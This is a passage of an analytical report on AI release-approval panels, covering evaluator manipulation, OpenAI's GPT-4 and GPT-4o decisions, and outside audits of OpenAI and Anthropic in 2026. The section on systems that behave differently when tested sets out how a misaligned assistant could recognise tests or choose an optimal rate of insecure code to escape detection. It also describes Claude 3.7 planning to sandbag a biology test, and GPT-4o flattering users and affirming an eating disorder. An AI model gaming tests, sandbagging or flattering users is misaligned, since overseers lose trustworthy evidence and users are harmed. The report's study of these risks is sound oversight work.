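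Suppose safety runs from 1 to 10, and an approver accepts if the expected score is at least 6. The evaluator knows only that the approver puts at least 40% on scores of 8 or more. In the worst case, the approver puts 40% on a score of exactly 8 and the other 60% on a single bad score w. If the evaluator recommends systems with that bad score with probability s, the approver will follow the recommendation only if

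0.4 × (8 − 6) ≥ 0.6 × s × (6 − w)

The evaluator has to satisfy this condition for every bad score because it doesn't know which one the approver fears. It can recommend every system that scores 5, but only 67% of those that score 4, 33% of those that score 2 and 27% of those that score 1.

An evaluator who knew the prior would concentrate its false passes on systems that were nearly safe enough, and would never pass the worst ones. An evaluator who is uncertain about the prior spreads its false passes over all unsafe systems, so the most dangerous sometimes get through. Kosterina shows that the same scheme is best for persuading every member of a large group whose priors cover the whole range. Diverse opinions on a unanimous panel could therefore change which unsafe systems it accepts, as well as how many.

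Piotr Dworczak and Alessandro Pavan, in *Preparing for the Worst but Hoping for the Best* (2022), consider a sender who worries that the receivers will learn something from another source. The sender first finds the reports that give it the best result in the worst case, then chooses the one among them that does best if its expectations are right.

In the running example, only full disclosure survives the first step. It guarantees a 30% chance of deployment, because no further information can change the approvers' minds. If the evaluator instead used a much stricter test than usual, one that left approvers 90% confident of safety after a pass, it would expect a 33.3% chance. But an outside source could then prove that just over eight ninths of the safe systems were safe, which would leave approvers slightly less than 50% confident in the rest of the systems that passed. The chance of deployment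 would fall to about 26.7%. A real developer might well take that gamble, because the worst case requires an outside source that reveals exactly the wrong information. Still, the more the evaluator fears what others might publish, the less it gains from a blurred report.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

Even several honest evaluators can mislead a panel if the system behaves well only during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, analyse AI systems that act strategically in this way. Their argument applies to any system that behaves as if it had intentions, whether or not it has them.

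They imagine a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and deploys it if none reveals deliberately insecure code. The prior probability that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would produce such code once deployed, is 50%. What a clean record shows depends on how a misaligned assistant behaves:

- If it writes insecure code on a fixed 1% of tasks, it would almost certainly fail a test. After a clean record, the odds that it is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000.
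- If it can recognise every test, it passes them all, and the probability stays at 50%.
- If it can't tell tests from real use but chooses its error rate strategically, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. It then escapes detection 37% of the time, so a clean record leaves a 27% chance that it is misaligned. If deployed for 10,000 tasks, it would introduce about ten vulnerabilities.

More tests help in the third case but not in the second. They can also be useless if the assistant can't recognise tests but sometimes sees clear signs that it is in real use, because it can behave well until it sees such a sign.

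For approvers, a system that recognises tests raises the false-pass rate of every evaluator at once. Suppose safe systems always pass, each test wrongly passes 20% of ordinary unsafe systems, and the errors are independent. With the usual 30% prior, an approver's confidence should be:

| Number of passes | No unsafe system recognises tests | 20% of unsafe systems recognise every test |
|---|---|---|
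| 1 | 68% | 54% |
| 2 | 91% | 65% |
| 3 | 98% | 67% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 68% |

In the last column, ten passes provide no more evidence than a single pass would if systems couldn't recognise tests. A majority of honest evaluators doesn't help, because the same systems fool them all. An approver should therefore ask each evaluator for evidence that the system couldn't tell it was being tested.

Systems can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 on a biology test where, according to its documentation, a high score would prevent deployment. The model planned to give some wrong answers to stay below 50%, then concluded that this was probably a test of its ethics and submitted the correct ones. A high score on a test of dangerous abilities still shows that a system has them, but a low score is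 good evidence of safety only if the system had no reason to hide its abilities or could not have known that the score mattered.

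## Two release decisions at OpenAI: GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Outsiders can follow two of OpenAI's release decisions in some detail. One was to launch GPT-4 in March 2023. The other was to release an update to a later model, GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew that update in April 2025 because the updated model flattered users. Neither decision was a pure k-of-n vote, and some of the facts most relevant to models of k-of-n voting are disputed or unknown.

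### The joint safety board

OpenAI and its partner Microsoft reviewed GPT-4 through a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft's policy statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds above which a model needed a review before its first release or a later deployment. In its own statement for the summit, OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy such models, and that GPT-4 was the first deployment to qualify.

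Teams at the two companies prepared the board's papers, which recorded how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. Red-teamers found that GPT-4 could sometimes save several hours of research into dangerous weapons, but that access to it was not enough to build one. Security experts found it poor at turning software flaws into working attacks. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources. OpenAI didn't say in its statement which of these results the board saw.

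It also doesn't name the board's members or give a quota, so it is unclear whether one company could outvote the other. If both companies had to agree, this was a two-of-two rule with the companies as approvers, and an evaluator would have gained nothing by briefing them separately. If a majority of individual members was enough, the company with more seats might have decided alone.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

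OpenAI also had a board of directors, which could fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, uses insiders' accounts to describe the directors' dealings with him in *The Optimist* (2025). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an extract from the book. In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later found that the safety board had approved only one.

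The extract also describes a test of GPT-4 in India before the model's release. According to Windows Central, Microsoft ran the test without the joint board's approval. An independent director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting. Altman had been at the meeting but had not told the directors about the test.

Toner made a broader complaint in a May 2024 podcast, which Fortune (2024) covered. She said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes".

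More testimony emerged in 2026 from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a former investor who runs a rival AI company. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Murati said she checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, whose account didn't match Altman's. According to AI Directory's summary of her testimony, she then made sure that the model went through the board.

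The accounts of this episode are hard to reconcile. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If Murati meant the same model, it did get a review. A news report on Sarkari Forms says that Tasha McCauley, another former director, also named GPT-4 Turbo but linked the dispute to a launch in India. She may have meant a separate episode from the GPT-4 test, or the report may have confused the two. Some coverage of the trial calls the safety board an internal OpenAI body, so it may not have been the joint board with Microsoft.

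The directors fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and he returned within days. A law firm later reviewed the firing and concluded that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", as Fortune (2024) reported. The published summary attributed the firing to a loss of trust but didn't explain what caused that loss. This finding doesn't directly contradict Toner, because directors could lose trust in what they hear about safety reviews without believing that a product is dangerous.

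The witnesses have interests of their own. Toner and McCauley voted to fire Altman, and Murati now runs another AI company. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported a verdict in favor of OpenAI and Altman in May 2026, but that case was about OpenAI's move away from its original structure, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told the directors about safety reviews. It is also unclear whether he knew his statement about the three enhancements was wrong.

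The case involves two groups of approvers who relied on different reports:

| | Joint safety board | OpenAI's directors |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Teams at both companies, plus some outside testers | Altman, reporting what the joint board had approved |
| Approvers | Members unknown | The board of directors |
| Quota | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who saw what | Papers on risks and tests | All heard that three enhancements had approval; Toner later found that one did |
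| What could be checked | The papers, against the tests behind them | The claim, against the joint board's actual decisions |

### Reports about a vote

In all the models so far, approvers know how the vote went, even if they are wrong about the system, but OpenAI's directors apparently didn't know. They heard a wrong statement about approvals, and they needed no technical knowledge to find that out.

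Suppose the joint board approved 90% of safe features and 20% of unsafe ones, like the test in the running example. A director who began 30% confident that a feature was safe should be 66% confident after learning that the board had approved it. If the chief executive reported an approval whatever the board had decided, the director should still be only 30% confident. If the board had actually turned the feature down, the right figure would be 5%. (Hagey's account, as summarised, doesn't say whether the board had rejected the other two enhancements or just hadn't approved them yet.)

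Even a real approval may have been weaker evidence than this. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Toner said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

If nobody can check a claim that a board has approved something, approvers should ignore it when the speaker always wants a release. But people who work with a chief executive every week tend to believe him. The claim in this case was also easy to check, which should discourage false ones. Suppose being caught would hurt a speaker four times as much as an undetected false claim would help. The speaker then has no reason to make a false claim if the chance of a check is above one in five. A panel can make the check automatic by getting each decision in writing from the body that made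 it.

If the reports are right, Microsoft's India test violated a more basic assumption, that nobody can deploy a system without the vote. In the running example, if one system in ten skips the vote, 7% of all systems are unsafe and deployed (0.1 × 0.7), even if the panel has perfect information about the rest. The robot proposal described at the start uses signatures to prevent this, but the joint board seems to have relied on the companies to submit their deployments. Murati's testimony concerns the same weakness, since a model can also avoid a vote if somebody convinces others that it doesn't need one.

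### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. One reply was "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

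OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Within the week it published a detailed account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is the main source for what happened inside the company. The tests it describes were:

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
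| Safety tests | Mainly malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No reported problem that blocked the launch |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some felt it was "slightly" off; some were concerned about tone and style |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
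| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process | None |

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the problem in GPT-4o for a while and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying related issues, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work hadn't yet become part of the release process. No one had explicitly told the expert testers to look for sycophancy either.

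OpenAI had tested the original GPT-4o much more widely. More than 100 outside red-teamers, together speaking 45 languages, had access to versions of it for several months before launch, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The account of the April update mentions no outside testing. OpenAI reserved red-teaming for potentially frontier models and risky new products, and it had expected this update to be "fairly subtle". Its staff therefore judged how much the model would change before they had the evidence to know.

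### Why the user trial misled

The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The trial then used the same kind of rating as part of its assessment of the new model, so a model that had learned to win users' approval was likely to do well.

Good results in such a trial can even be a mild warning. Suppose that one update in ten is too flattering, and that 95% of flattering updates do well in the trial, compared with 80% of the others. A good result then raises the chance that the update is too flattering from 10% to about 12%. Suppose also that the experts feel uneasy about 60% of flattering updates and 15% of the others. Their unease then quadruples the odds, raising the chance to about 35%. With these invented numbers, OpenAI should have held the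 update back if releasing a flattering model was at least twice as bad as delaying a good one.

OpenAI's staff considered whether the experts' unease, based on a few subjective impressions, justified withholding an update with good test results. They decided to launch it because the trial users had responded well. The company has since described this decision as "the wrong call". It wrote only that "we" decided, without naming a person or committee or mentioning a vote.

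| | The April 2025 update |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | OpenAI's own staff, with ratings from trial users |
| Approvers | Unnamed decision-makers at OpenAI |
| Quota | None described |
| Who saw what | The decision-makers knew of the test results, the trial results and the experts' unease |
| What could be checked | Flattery, if someone had tested for it; outsiders couldn't check anything before launch |

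Nothing in this account suggests that anyone chose the tests to get a bad update approved. But manipulation, as defined earlier, depends on effects, so an innocent choice of tests can count. It is unclear from the account whether OpenAI's research had already produced a usable test for sycophancy. If it had, leaving that test out made a bad release more likely than full disclosure would have. If it hadn't, the omission reflects the limits of what OpenAI could measure. Unlike in the cases of selective reporting, nobody appears to have hidden results, since the decision-makers had the one piece of evidence that pointed the right way and gave it too little weight.

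If the standard tests, the user trial and the expert testers had each counted as one vote, a two-of-three rule would have approved the update and a unanimous rule would have blocked it. Neither the standard tests nor the user trial could detect sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour issues, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches because of qualitative signals even when user trials look good, which gives the expert testers something closer to a veto. In the invented example, a strict veto would also hold up 15% of the good updates. OpenAI also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

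### OpenAI's release procedure in 2026

OpenAI has also changed who gets safety reports and who can stop a release. In December 2023, a month after Altman's firing and return, it announced an internal Safety Advisory Group that would send its reports to leadership and the directors at the same time. ETV Bharat reported that leadership would decide on releases and the directors could reverse those decisions. Directors who receive the group's reports no longer depend on the chief executive to tell them what it found, so in the models' terms this group's reports have changed from private to public.

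The advisory group still consists of OpenAI's own leaders. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

In May 2024, the directors created a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees major releases, according to OpenAI (2025). Fortune (2024) reported that Altman was initially a member but left that September, when the committee gained the authority to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. By November 2025 the committee had four members, and its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter told reporters that agreements with state officials largely confirmed the committee's existing powers, according to Fortune (2025).

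A power to delay reverses the usual approval rule, because a release goes ahead unless enough members object. If m of n members must object to stop it, the release needs only n − m + 1 members who don't. It is unclear how many of the four must object. The choice would matter if an evaluator could brief them separately, as these figures from the running example show:

| Objections needed to delay | Equivalent approval rule | Coordinated private reports | Public test |
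|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 70% | 60% |
| 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 90% | 60% |

If the committee needs a majority to delay a release, it is therefore as easy to manipulate as a four-member panel that needs only two approvals. Giving all four members the same reports removes the difference. The calculation also assumes that members who think a system is probably unsafe will object. A release goes ahead if they stay silent or never hear about it.

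Critics question the committee's independence. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, notes that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Directors on both boards have a duty to the foundation's mission but must also consider the company's investors, so they may demand less evidence before a launch than an outsider would.

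In 2026, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach. The new document covers cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation, among other risks, but it defines systemic risk in terms of severe harm. An update that merely flatters people might not meet that definition. Catching such an update before launch would then depend mostly on the behaviour tests OpenAI promised in May 2025 and on how much weight its staff gave to the expert testers.

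## Outside evaluators at AI companies in 2026

The companies ran most of the tests behind those two decisions themselves. By late 2026, outside evaluators had a bigger role. Some worked inside the companies for weeks or months, and governments could inspect some models. How much protection this gives depends on who picks the evaluator, who picks the test, who gets the full report and who can stop a release.

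### Auditors by 31 December

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety that contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the dates followed in early December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

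The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor in December and release a model in January, before the auditor had reported anything. The list of deadlines includes no common test and no penalty for a bad audit. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives audit firms a reason to be only as strict as they need to be to look credible.

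The board committee could matter more than the auditor because directors can overrule management. But under the accord, the committee reviews compliance and doesn't have to approve individual releases.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own assignment:

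- Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the training and controls meant to keep them, or their successors, safe.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the tests that OpenAI itself uses for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without really doing it), as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.

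Outside testers used to get only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because by then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time, and a misaligned model could have sabotaged its successor. Tests of a finished model also reveal little about the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. The objection about timing also applies to a k-of-n rule that covers only public releases, since the approvers have no vote on what the company does with the model before release.

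Critics say OpenAI has delivered less than it promised. In September, Altman pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

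An OpenAI director learned about Microsoft's India test of GPT-4 from an employee after a board meeting. An employee with similar information might not share it with an assessor who had to involve the company first.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but says the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible because the accord asked for less than Altman pledged.

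Apollo did win the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. If Apollo eventually reports finding no problem, readers will at least know how restricted its search was.

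### Governments and a possible standards body

A company can't replace a government reviewer with a friendlier one, but it can sometimes refuse the review. In June 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the US government review its models before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The reviews fall under an executive order that companies can choose whether to follow.

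California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is compulsory, but companies don't need the state's permission for a release. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, advises on how to carry out the law. Under the law, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can verify the claims. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A company still chooses its own tests, but it takes a bigger risk if it misreports the results.

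The Carnegie report concludes that California needs a stronger supply of evaluators who know how to check claims. Its list of contributors shows how small the field is. One writer works at Transluce, another has since moved to Anthropic, and a third has moved to California's emergency agency. One adviser has joined OpenAI. These ties suggest that a panel of experts independent of the companies and of one another would be hard to assemble, though they don't discredit the report.

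The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). But providers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so an unsafe one could be in use before the Commission acts.

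Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. A single body would stop companies from picking lenient evaluators. But if the companies controlled it, they could agree on lenient tests for everyone.

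Rubio-Licht describes two other proposals. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require leading laboratories to embed outside evaluators. Elon Musk wants the major American companies and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to test one another's models before release. Rivals have a good reason to look for faults, and in theory evaluators with opposite aims reveal the truth when they can prove what they find. But companies that expected to review each other's models for years might be lenient with one another.

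Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wants companies to be required to fix the problems testers find, and a way to tell outsiders about failed checks. She fears that evaluations could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise".

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic chose all three, though it says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies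 give it access to their models and free use of them.

METR had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they used about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

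*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

METR concluded in November that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

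Readers can't check much of the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic told them that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. The result was three levels of knowledge:

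| | Reader of the public report | METR, which saw the full version | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement | METR's estimate and part of the evidence | The estimate and all the evidence METR used | Its own estimates and all its data |
| Algorithmic progress, bottlenecks and forecasts | That METR saw evidence on them | The evidence itself | The evidence, and anything it didn't share |
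| Unreleased models | METR's analysis of their scores | Scores and staff interviews | The models themselves |
| Computing power spent on safety | That Anthropic dropped the check | That Anthropic dropped the check | The true figure |

### The August risk report

Anthropic had published a risk report in August, and METR read a private version of it. The two versions gave different impressions of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In public, Anthropic wrote that the research had sped up a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

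A reader who thought beforehand that any factor from 1 to 3 was equally likely would expect 1.5 after reading "less than two", but something close to 2 after reading the private version. This resembles the earlier models of true but vague reports.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but they think the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after that review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on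 current models.

There is no evidence that the vague wording got an unsafe system released, so the episode doesn't meet this report's definition of manipulation. Anthropic also let METR publish a conclusion that was less favorable to the company than its own public statement, and an evaluator determined to hide bad news would have blocked that conclusion first.

METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report shows that missing evidence can mislead in the other direction. In February, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey that METR found too small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence,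 including METR's own tests. Two approvers with the same threshold could therefore vote differently on the same model, even if both reasoned correctly from the evidence they had seen.

### Who controls the evaluator's words

Anthropic's rights over METR's published text have varied between projects. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and METR then approved the final text (METR, 2026).

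For another review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. In the November study, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Under the employee-like arrangement that began in October, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

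The right to disclose redactions matters because readers can treat missing evidence as a warning only if they know it is missing.

A redaction is a weaker warning the more often the company would also redact good news. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a system is safe, the evaluator knows the truth, and the company always redacts a bad result. If the company would also redact a good result one time in ten, a redaction should cut the reader's confidence to 29% (0.08 / 0.28). If it would redact a good result nine times in ten, confidence should fall only to 78% (0.72 / 0.92). Anthropic's stated reason for redacting would apply to many reassuring results as well as worrying ones, so readers can infer little about which kind it removed.

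METR takes no money for its evaluations, but it can still have an incentive to keep its access to companies. It acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect that access. One member of the November team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

### Who has a vote

None of these arrangements gives several independent bodies a binding vote on a release.

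| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who picks the test | Who gets the full report | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | No common test | No recipient specified | The company |
| US review before release | The government is the evaluator | The government | The government | The company |
| OpenAI's pilot | OpenAI | The assessors, within agreed limits | The assessors and OpenAI | OpenAI |
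| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, using the data it receives | METR and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| SB 53 | The company | The company, though the state can check its claims | The company | The company |
| EU powers | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, within the EU |
| Proposed standards body | The body would be the evaluator | The body | Undecided | Undecided |

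Europe comes closest to a k-of-n approval rule. A model stays on the market there only if the company wants to sell it and the European Commission doesn't step in. This is a little like a two-of-two rule, except that the Commission's silence counts as acceptance.

Several of the conditions for manipulation are already present. In most cases the company picks the evaluator and limits what the evaluator can examine. The company also knows more than the evaluator, who knows more than the public. Few arrangements require anyone to register tests in advance. The company has no panel of voters whose differences it could exploit, but it doesn't need one because it makes the deployment decision itself.

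Giving the existing evaluators votes would not be enough, because they study different questions. Suppose OpenAI's four assessors each had a vote and a release needed three. A model with a serious flaw that only Apollo could find would still get the other three votes. The earlier example with separate tests for hacking, biology and privacy had the same weakness. Specialised assessors would each need a veto over their own area.

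The voters might also share more evidence than they appear to. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical help to the European Commission's AI Office. If a company's auditor, a regulator and a standards body all relied on METR's results, their three votes would be based on the same evidence.

### Secrecy and shared evidence

Companies have serious reasons to keep some evidence confidential. Anthropic argues that some of it could help malicious actors and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish reasoned conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If he is right, full publication could speed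 up the research that METR was investigating.

Companies can also make confidentiality a condition of access. According to METR's account of its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR prepared a private report for each of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in May, and the companies then approved what non-public evidence it could use. If METR had not agreed to confidentiality, they might not have let it test their internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions in the November study but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

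Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, makes the opposite case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that outside scientists should be able to judge the evidence for themselves and should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying. Publication would also expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the company, and help companies learn from one another's safety work. She adds that most of the companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify, so evaluators should focus on producing new evidence.

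In the models of k-of-n voting, every approver has to see the same evidence to remove the advantage of private reports, but the public doesn't. A panel could read the full report in a secure room at the company, much as OpenAI's assessors work on site. If each reader had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 6% with three readers and 45% with thirty.

This would not satisfy Cotra, because outsiders still couldn't judge the evaluators. It would also be hard to combine with Musk's proposal. Anthropic could show a regulator how its research is speeding up without helping a competitor, but a panel of rival companies would consist of the developers it is keeping the details from.
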